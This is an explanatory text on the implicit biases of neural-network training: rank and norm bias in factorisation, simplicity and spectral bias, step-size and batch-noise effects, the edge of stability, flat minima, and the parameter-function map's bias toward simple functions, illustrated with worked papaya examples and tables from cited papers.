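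Razin and Cohen (2020) show in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that no other norm describes the bias either, by constructing problems in which every norm grows toward infinity during training. This can happen even with a 2 × 2 table in which the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is unknown. Any perfect fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1.

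With small random starting weights, the determinant of AB is positive about half the time. Each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size, as in the equation above, so none reaches zero in finite time and the determinant cannot change sign. If training has brought the two known 1s into place and the bottom-right entry down to 0.01, a positive determinant requires 0.01x > 1, so x is above 100. As the bottom-right entry approaches 0, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table. Meanwhile, the table gets closer to a rank-one table with entries x, 1, 1 and 1/x.

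Razin's thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), concludes that minimising rank may be a more useful description of the bias than minimising a norm. The example also shows that a simple fit can predict badly. If the missing entry were a rating, its prediction would get worse as training continued.

### Simple functions first

In the factorisation model, training fits the strongest patterns first, and something similar seems to happen in ordinary networks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. They trained convolutional networks with four convolutional layers on three two-class image tasks, and a fully connected network with two layers of 256 units on an artificial 100-dimensional task whose labels depend on a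 straight line plus a sine wave. They used plain SGD without regularisers and repeated each run ten times.

Accuracy alone can't show whether two classifiers have learned the same thing, so the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much a network's guess reduces uncertainty about the true label. They then measured how much the guess reduces that uncertainty when the linear classifier's guess is already known. The difference between the two measurements is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. Any two fairly accurate classifiers will overlap to some extent, so they also calculated this share for a control that was right equally often but made its mistakes at random. The table gives the shares when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier.

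| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Line plus sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(The main text of the paper assigns 0.80 and 0.31 to the first-or-last-five task, but its appendix assigns them as above. The appendix is probably right, since two classifiers with 58% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would give a control share of about 0.03.)

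The linear classifier explains much more than the control on every task. The gap is largest on the first-or-last-five task, but there Nakkiran and colleagues had trained the linear classifier to imitate the network's predictions, which makes a high share easier to get. As training went on, the network learned things the linear classifier could not explain, but the part the classifier did explain hardly shrank, even after the network fitted every training example. In a follow-up with an 18-layer network, convolutional networks of two, four and six layers explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its performance, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for the controls. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

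This order depends on where training starts. In a small two-dimensional problem with 10% of the labels wrong, Nakkiran and colleagues compared two starting points that both got 88% of the training examples right. They reached one by running 100 steps of SGD from random weights, and the other by fitting the training data together with extra randomly labelled points. From the second starting point, SGD went on to fit the training data but didn't improve on new data. SGD's success therefore depends on starting from something simple, because it doesn't remove complexity that is already there.

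Complexity can also be measured by frequency, which is how rapidly the output changes as the input changes. Networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias. Theorists had derived this tendency for simplified models of training, and Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured it in modern image networks in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. They added a wave to the CIFAR-10 labels by taking some of the probability from each image's true class and spreading it equally across all ten classes. The amount they moved depended on where the image's overall brightness (the norm of its pixel values) fell on the wave. A network has learned the wave when its predictions on held-out images match the altered labels better than the original ones.

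Networks learned waves of low enough frequency almost at once, but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes. One network began to fit a wave of intermediate frequency at around pass 150. Larger networks learned high frequencies more easily.

Smoother functions do not always generalise better. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also blended pairs of held-out images in 50 to 100 steps and recorded how the network's output changed. During training, the function became smoother between images of the same class but changed more sharply between images of different classes. Both effects were stronger in more accurate networks, and changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the function's overall frequency. A function kept to low frequencies everywhere would lack the sharp boundaries between classes that a good classifier needs.

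### Estimating the bias from training runs

For most practical networks, nobody can derive the bias by hand. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to estimate it from the trained weights. They assume that these weights minimise L(w) + R(w), where R is an unknown penalty. At a minimum, the gradient of R must equal minus the gradient of L, which is easy to compute. They then choose a form for R, such as λ‖w‖², and find the λ that best matches this gradient.

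In the papaya regression from earlier, for example, x was (0.2, 0.4), the target was 1, and the first step of gradient descent took w from zero to (0.5, 1). At that point the gradient of the loss is (−0.2, −0.4) and the gradient of λ‖w‖² is (λ, 2λ), so the two cancel when λ = 0.2. Stopping after one step therefore gives the same weights as training to the end with weight decay of 0.2. Stopping after two steps is equivalent to weight decay of 0.067.

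Rudoler and colleagues first checked the method on cases with known answers. It recovered penalties they had added to the loss of deep networks, except when the penalties were very large or very small. In linear regression with ten features, theory predicts that early stopping acts like a penalty with 55 coefficients, and the method recovered them from ten runs with different targets. It also recovered the known effect of step size.

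Rudoler and colleagues then studied dropout, which engineers add deliberately but whose effect has no simple formula in deep networks. In linear models, it acts much like weight decay that adapts to the data. They trained 480 networks on MNIST, with three or five hidden layers, widths of 128, 256 or 512, eight dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, and ten random starting points for each combination. The best-fitting weight-decay penalty, λ‖w‖², explained only a small part of the gradient. For ten of the networks, they replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and trained again from the same starting weights. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.86% with neither, and 97.85% with the penalty. All of these networks fitted every training example, so dropout affected which perfect fit they reached. Ordinary weight decay of the estimated strength did not reproduce this effect.

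The method can't detect every kind of implicit bias. As the papaya regression approaches its perfect fit, the estimated λ goes to zero, yet training still favours the minimum-norm solution. The estimate measures how far a procedure accepts higher training loss in exchange for something else, so it misses a preference among settings with equal loss, which leaves no gradient to measure.

### What each bias depends on

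The maximum-margin result depends on the loss function. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that it fails for losses that fall off too slowly. If the loss falls as 1/q, for instance, where q is an example's score, an example with half the score of another counts four times as much however large the weights are, so the more distant examples never lose their influence.

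The solution can also depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, led to the same separator. With Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each parameter, the solution still pointed in a different direction after two million passes through a small dataset. They also cite later work showing that the final direction under AdaGrad, a related method, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

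Architecture and starting weights can change the bias even when the model class stays the same. Vardi discusses networks that compute Σⱼ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, which can express the same functions as an ordinary linear classifier. These networks favour classifiers that use few features when trained for long enough. But if the starting weights are large and training stops at some fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, they favour a small Euclidean norm, as the ordinary classifier does. Theorems about infinitely long training don't capture this difference.

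Vardi says the bias of non-homogeneous networks is not well understood. These include residual networks, whose skip connections carry signals past some layers. For networks with max(0, ·) units, Lyu and Li's proof also assumes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas engineers train with sizeable steps and random batches.

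## Flat minima, step size and gradient noise

Large steps and random batches both affect which perfect fit to the data training reaches. Many researchers think they steer training toward flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away, and that networks at flat minima predict better on new data.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how much the loss curves in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most curved direction.

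### Large steps and sharp minima

For a single parameter w with loss ½Sw², the minimum is at zero and the curvature is S. The gradient is Sw, so a step of size h turns w into (1 − hS)w. If h is 0.1 and S is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w converges while jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. If S is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and after ten steps w is 58 times as far from the minimum as it started. Gradient descent diverges once S exceeds 2/h. With many parameters, the same rule holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can't settle into a minimum whose sharpness (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue) is above 2/h.

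We can watch the step size choose between perfect fits in the smallest factorisation model, where the product ab has to match a target. Let the target be 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect fit, and the sharpness there is a² + b², which is lowest at a = b = 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, gradient descent ends at these points:

| Step size h | Final a | Final b | Sharpness | Limit 2/h |
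|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

With a step size of 0.6, the limit of 3.33 rules out the first endpoint, whose sharpness is 4.47. With a step size of 0.4, the limit is 5 and doesn't rule it out, yet training still ended somewhere flatter. This happened because a step of size h multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²(ab − 1)², whereas infinitely small steps keep it at its starting value of 4. The early steps therefore shrink a² − b², and among the perfect fits a smaller difference means a lower sharpness.

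### The loss that gradient descent follows

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out this second effect for any smooth loss. They compared a gradient step with gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take. Gradient flow moves with velocity −∇L, and the gradient changes along the way. After time h, ignoring terms of order h³, the flow has reached

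w − h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. An ordinary step uses the old gradient throughout and lands at w − h∇L. The difference, −(h²/2)H∇L, is what an extra velocity of −(h/2)H∇L would produce over time h. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², gradient descent stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss,

L(w) + (h/4)‖∇L(w)‖².

For example, on the quadratic with hS = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

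The extra term penalises steep places. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, so it doesn't favour one perfect fit over another and affects only the path training takes to reach one. In the factorisation model, the modified loss is L·(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)), which pushes a² + b² down while L is above zero. Barrett and Dherin add that the penalty doesn't help training escape a poor local minimum.

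In their main experiment, Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data exactly, those trained with larger steps had smaller gradients around the solution, higher test accuracy and more tolerance to random noise in their weights. Because the step size affects many things at once, a stronger test is to add the squared gradient norm to the loss directly. When they did this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

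### What random batches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. Suppose each pass through the data uses m batches in random order, with losses L₁ to L_m. By the time SGD reaches batch j, each earlier batch k has moved the weights by −h∇L_k and so changed the gradient of batch j by −hH_j∇L_k, where H_j is the Hessian of L_j. Over all possible orders, each pair of different batches contributes in each direction half the time. Gradient flow on L over the same total time contains the same contributions, plus one from each batch acting on itself. SGD lacks these self-contributions, and their absence is equivalent to a penalty. On average, SGD follows

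L + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖² = L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The last term measures how much the gradients differ between batches. If half the batches have a gradient of +1 for some parameter and the other half −1, the full gradient for that parameter is zero, so full-batch descent would not change it. For SGD, the difference between batches adds h/4 to the loss. When the batch size B is much smaller than the dataset, this term is proportional to h/B, so halving the batch size increases it as much as doubling the step size.

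Smith and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra channels. With ordinary SGD, test accuracy was highest at a step size of 1/64, 16 times the step size that gave the highest training accuracy. They then added the penalty to the loss explicitly, replacing h with an adjustable coefficient, and trained with a small step size. The best coefficient was also 1/64. With the penalty added, the same step size was best for both training and test accuracy, so large steps no longer had a special advantage on new data.

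A rival explanation treats SGD as a sampler at a temperature of h/B and attributes good generalisation to the random noise itself. To test this against the penalty, Smith and colleagues took several shorter steps on each batch before moving to the next. Keeping the total distance the same leaves the noise unchanged to first order but weakens the penalty. With 16 short steps per batch, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8% with the same number of passes through the data. They conclude that the temperature isn't what matters, at least for this network and dataset.

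The experiments support the penalty better than the derivation does. The derivation requires the number of batches per epoch, m, times the step size, h, to be small, but the product is about 24 with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a step size of 1/64. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and accept that higher-order terms may matter at practical step sizes.

In one setting, noise clearly does move the weights towards flatter minima. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with squared error and fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. This noise keeps the gradients from vanishing even where the network fits the clean labels perfectly, so the weights keep drifting among the perfect fits. The drift lowers the squared gradient of the network's output with respect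 to its weights, summed over the training examples. In the factorisation model this quantity is a² + b², so label noise would carry the weights along the curve ab = 1 to its flattest point. Ordinary batch noise has no such lasting effect because it fades out at a perfect fit.

### The edge of stability

The h/4 formula also breaks down near the limit of 2/h. On the quadratic with hS = 2.5, a real step multiplies w by −1.5, while flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.004 and would converge almost at once. This matters because full-batch gradient descent normally operates very close to the limit, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*.

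In their experiments, sharpness rose through most of training while it was below 2/h, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it passed 2/h, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, as on the quadratic, and the loss spiked. The swings would have grown forever on the quadratic, but in the networks sharpness levelled off at or just above 2/h, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They observed it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small transformer, and also with momentum, which changes the limit on sharpness.

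Step size can have a very large effect on sharpness. When a VGG network (an older design for image recognition) was trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep sharpness below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The limit on sharpness at that step size is 12.5, less than 1% of the peak under gradient flow. In another run, reducing the step size partway through raised the limit from 200 to 300, and sharpness immediately began to climb toward the new limit.

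*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why the swings don't grow forever. In a valley with loss ½S(z)x², x is the position across the valley, z is the position along its floor, and the walls get steeper as z increases. Other parts of the loss push z forward, so S rises. When S passes 2/h, where h is the step size, x swings from one wall to the other, a little further each time. The gradient along the floor includes ½S′(z)x², where S′ is the rate at which the walls steepen. Because x is squared, this term has the same sign on both walls, so every swing pushes z back toward the wider part of the valley. Eventually S drops below 2/h, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

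Let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/h. To a good approximation, each step then changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + hy)x and y → y + h(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. Sharpness falls whenever x² is above 2α/β. Under several assumptions, including that only one direction is unstable, Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to the path of an algorithm that minimises L while keeping sharpness at or below 2/h. When several directions reach the limit, sharpness settles somewhat above 2/h, according to *Edge Flow* (2026).

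Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the swings to get a smooth path that closely matched long training runs on various networks. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, which they also tested, was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. For full-batch training at ordinary step sizes, a ceiling on sharpness therefore describes the bias better than a penalty on the gradient does. Why sharpness keeps rising toward the ceiling remains unexplained.

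With random batches, sharpness settles below 2/h, and smaller batches bring it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the gap from the same feedback loop. Sharpness is steady only if the average of x² equals 2α/β. Gradient noise with variance σ² along the most curved direction adds h²σ² to x² at every step, so the swings must shrink by the same amount, which requires sharpness to be below 2/h. Solving for the balance gives a gap of

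hβσ²/(4α).

Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which makes the gap larger. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps measured in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 agree with the formula. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) identifies a different quantity that does reach 2/h under SGD, namely the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient.

### Why flat minima might generalise

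The results so far do not concern new data, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim a link between sharpness and generalisation. The idea of such a link goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997), which argued from description length. If the loss may rise by at most τ, a parameter in a direction of curvature S can move by √(2τ/S) either way, and the wider this range, the less precisely the parameter needs to be specified. Multiplying the curvature by 100 makes the range ten times narrower, so specifying the parameter takes about 3.3 more bits. A flat minimum is simpler in that it takes fewer bits to describe, and simpler solutions should overfit less.

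Another argument is that flat minima are more robust. The loss on new papayas is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on the training papayas, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 and the shape stays the same, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.01 when the curvature is 2, and by 0.5 when it is 100.

The best-known experimental support for the idea that flat minima generalise better comes from Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues' *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. The large-batch networks fitted the training data about equally well, but their test accuracy was lower in all six cases, by between about 0.2 and 5 percentage points. The loss also rose much faster as the weights moved away from the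 large-batch solutions. This link between sharpness and test accuracy is a correlation across two batch sizes, and batch size also affects other things, such as the number of steps in each pass through the data.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness can change even when the network's function stays the same. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes f(x) = v · max(0, ux) and has one training example, with x = 1 and target 1. With the loss ½(f − 1)², the weights u = v = 1 fit perfectly and have a sharpness of u² + v² = 2. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, because max(0, cux) = c · max(0, ux) for any c > 0, but it raises the sharpness to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. With a factor of 100, the sharpness is about 10,000.

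The same rescaling works in any network with max(0, ·) units. If we multiply the weights and biases going into a layer by a positive number a and divide the weights coming out of it by a, the function doesn't change, but we can make the sharpness as large as we like. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) shows that widening a network can have a similar effect. If we take the hidden unit above with u = v = 1 and replace it with two copies, each with half of the output weight, the function stays the same but the sharpness rises from 2 to 2.5.

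So sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. In the factorisation example, the three step sizes led to minima with sharpness 4.47, 3.65 and 2.00, but ab was 1 in every case, so the flatter minima predicted no better. The rescaling also weakens the two motivating arguments, since both depend on a shift of 0.1 meaning the same thing for every weight. After the rescaling, that shift is 1% of u and the whole of v.

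In practice, though, networks start from similar random weights and follow similar training procedures, rather than being rescaled arbitrarily. Among the solutions they reach, the flatter ones might still generalise better. One could also measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. In the one-unit network, raising both weights by 1% raises the output by about 2%, whatever the scaling. The local learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy, also avoids the rescaling problem. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) point out in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that it stays the same under any smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse.

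### Does sharpness predict test error?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and comparing over 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap. The best predictors included measures of how far the weights could move, relative to their size, before the network did worse on its training data. Several measures based on the norms of the weights were negatively correlated with the gap they were meant to predict.

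The result has not held up well in newer settings. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as large pretrained image and language models that they fine-tuned. Their measures of sharpness, which rescaling can't change, correlated poorly with test error and mostly reflected training settings such as the step size, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data. Plausibly, Jiang and colleagues' networks came from a setting in which large steps produced both flat minima and good predictions, so flatness could predict low test error without causing it.

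Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how much volume different minima fill in parameter space as the amount of training data changes. With little data, some sharp minima generalise well, but training rarely finds them because they fill so little volume. With more data, the same minima become large relative to the others. On this account, flatness helps to explain which minimum training finds, but whether that minimum generalises well depends on the data. The description-length argument would need flatness to explain both.

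### Training without gradient noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested whether random batches are essential by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without them. Test accuracy was about 95.7% with SGD but only about 75% with full-batch gradient descent over the same number of passes through the data. Full-batch training takes one step per pass where SGD takes hundreds, so much of this difference could come from too little training. Geiping and colleagues then trained for ten times as many passes, clipped very large gradients, and added an explicit penalty on the gradient norm of the kind that Smith and colleagues had derived. These changes brought accuracy within about half a percentage point of SGD, and a stronger penalty computed on small batches brought it level.

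This is good evidence that the randomness of the gradient isn't necessary, at least for image classification at this scale. It fits the experiment with 16 short steps per batch, where the noise was the same to first order but accuracy fell. It is weaker evidence about the bias that comes with the noise, because the explicit penalty was designed to copy that bias. Replacing SGD in this way removes the random order of the batches but keeps the preference for regions where gradients are small and similar across examples. Noise may still matter in other settings, such as training with label noise, which Blanc and colleagues studied.

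## The bias of network architectures toward simple functions

Step size, batch size and starting weights all influence which function training finds among those that fit the training data perfectly. But some functions may be easier to find than others regardless of the training method, because far more parameter settings produce them.

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. It is many-to-one, since different settings can compute the same function, as in the rescaled network with one hidden unit. To study the map separately from training, researchers draw parameters at random, without any data, and check which function the network computes. The probability of getting a function f, P(f), is the total probability of the parameter settings that compute f. These probabilities make up the network's prior over functions.

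### A network small enough to count

Suppose we record only whether a papaya is orange (x₁ = 1) or green (x₁ = 0), and soft (x₂ = 1) or firm (x₂ = 0). A network with two hidden units calls a papaya tasty if

v₁·max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) + v₂·max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) > 0.

Let each of the weights a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ be −1, 0 or 1, and let v₁ and v₂ be −1 or 1. That gives 3⁴ × 2² = 324 settings. A green, firm papaya always scores zero, so the network never calls it tasty. There are eight ways to label the other three kinds, and the network can express all of them. A uniform draw over functions would give each a probability of 12.5%. A uniform draw over parameters gives very different results:

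| Papayas the network calls tasty | Settings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 59.0% |
| Orange, soft or both | 31 | 9.6% |
| All orange ones | 25 | 7.7% |
| All soft ones | 25 | 7.7% |
| Only orange, firm ones | 23 | 7.1% |
| Only green, soft ones | 23 | 7.1% |
| Only orange, soft ones | 4 | 1.2% |
| Orange or soft, but not both | 2 | 0.6% |

"None" is so common partly because v₁ and v₂ are both −1 in 81 of the settings, and then the sum can never be positive. "Orange or soft, but not both" needs one unit that responds only to orange, firm papayas, another that responds only to green, soft ones, and v₁ = v₂ = 1. Only two settings meet these conditions, and they differ only in which unit responds to which kind of papaya.

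Suppose someone tastes an orange, firm papaya and a green, soft one, and both are tasty. Only two functions fit, and they disagree about papayas that are both orange and soft. If we draw functions uniformly, the two are equally likely. If we draw parameters uniformly and keep the settings that fit, 31 of the 33 settings (94%) call an orange, soft papaya tasty. This preference exists without gradient descent. It would lead to a wrong prediction if the true rule were "not both".

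### Seven inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did the same for a larger network in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018). The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, which compute max(0, ·), and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ parameter settings from several distributions and counted how often each function appeared.

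Some functions came up again and again, although 10¹⁰ draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If this pattern holds for every function, the most common is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least common. This is an extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ draws cannot measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

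To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and compressed it. Their Lempel–Ziv measure cuts the string into pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared earlier. It averages the number of pieces over reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplies by log₂ 128 = 7, except that it assigns a constant string a complexity of 7. The string 010101… has three pieces (0, 1 and the rest) in either direction, so its complexity is 21.

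Every function with a high probability had a low complexity. This also held for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on part of a function's outputs, its error on the rest rose with the function's complexity, and on truly random functions it did no better than guessing. The error also rose with complexity among functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the pattern was not just due to a bias toward functions that nearly always give the same answer.

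Image classifiers have far too many possible functions to estimate the probability of each by counting how often it appears in random draws. The researchers instead estimated the probability of a set of labels using a Gaussian process, which is known to be equivalent to a network with infinitely wide layers and random weights. They checked this approximation on ten MNIST digits, where 10⁷ random draws from an ordinary network gave very similar probabilities. They then set the weights of a four-layer convolutional network at random 250 times and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each time. Less probable labellings were more complex, meaning that more of the images lay close to a boundary between classes.

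In another test, they sorted the ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 into two groups, and estimated the probability that a random network would match all 10,000 training labels. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they corrupted more of the labels. The prior therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, unlike the capacity of the model class.

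### Why probable functions are simple

An argument from algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of computer programs, suggests why probability and simplicity go together. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f. Suppose a program g lists all the parameter settings, to some finite precision, and works out which function each one computes. From that list, g can calculate P(f) for every function and assign each a binary code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. A code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits is long enough. Since g and the code word together specify f, the shortest program for f can't be much longer than the two combined:

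K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c is the length of g plus a constant. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

Each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have.

No program can compute K(f) for every f. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore replaced it with a compression-based estimate K̃ and proposed

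P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound applies to many kinds of map besides neural networks, including the one from an RNA sequence to the shape it folds into.

The argument requires many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The map must be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce outputs that look random but have short programs, like the digits of π, because compression would wrongly rate these as complex. The map must also be much simpler than a typical output. This holds for a network with many yes-or-no inputs, because a typical function of n such inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down, while the instructions for running the network grow only in proportion to log n. With seven inputs, however, a function takes only 128 bits, the space of 16 characters of text. Any ordinary program that runs a neural network is longer than that, so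 c exceeds K(f) and the strict bound allows any probability up to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the agreement that Valle Pérez and colleagues found at this size, which is an empirical result.

The bound also doesn't show that a map is biased. It only rules out functions that are both complex and highly probable. If every function had the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound would still hold, because no function is much more complex than 128 bits. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that it is not yet known which systems show such a bias.

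A simple function can also have a low probability. In the papaya network, "orange and soft" is at least as simple to state as "orange and firm", but only 4 settings produce it, compared with 23 for "orange and firm". *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come only from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs is limited. We may still want to learn a function that is simple but improbable.

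### A theorem about random networks

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a bias directly, using a different definition of simplicity. Their networks sort strings of n bits into two classes, and a function counts as simple if changing a string's class requires changing many of its bits.

If a function that sorts strings of n bits into two classes is drawn uniformly from all such functions, flipping one well-chosen bit of an input is usually enough to change its class. If the bits are chosen at random, it takes two flips on average. For a very wide ReLU network with random weights and large n, the nearest string in the other class differs on average in at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits. The number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For 1,000 bits, this gives an average of at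 least about 5 well-chosen flips, or about 333 random ones.

A rough calculation shows why so many random flips are needed. Let Q be the variance of the network's output before it is converted into a class. Flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount whose variance is at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes were independent, h flips would give a total variance of at most about 4Qh/n, which reaches Q only at h = n/4. With fewer flips, the change is usually too small to reverse the output's sign.

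The proof treats the network as a Gaussian process, so it is exact only for infinite width. However, the predicted growth with n also appeared in finite networks with two hidden layers, and on MNIST it was still present after training.

Parity, the function that outputs whether the number of ones in the input is odd, is simple in the sense that it has a very short program. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, and De Palma and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the probability of a random network computing parity is exponentially small in n. Random networks therefore favour functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input, a narrower group than functions with short programs.

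### Weakening the bias

These results leave open whether the bias toward simple functions is why networks generalise. One test is to weaken the bias and see whether generalisation gets worse. This is hard with ReLU networks, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the output if there are no added constants. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) instead uses tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks, raising the standard deviation σ_w of the random weights leads to a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

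They studied the same functions of seven inputs with a ten-layer network, 40 units wide. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias toward simple functions was weaker but still enormous, with the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. (They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on examples the network keeps getting wrong, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced because plain SGD often failed to fit these functions.)

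When the target function was simple, the network with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than the one with σ_w = 1. It typically found functions more complex than the target, while the network with σ_w = 1 typically found simpler ones. Both networks generalised badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

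A factor of 10²⁵ is not enough because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this at σ_w = 1. A slightly weaker bias can leave nearly all of the prior on complex functions. If the probability falls as 2^(−0.8K), for example, functions with complexity 100 are collectively 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as probable as those with complexity 20, even though each one is far less probable.

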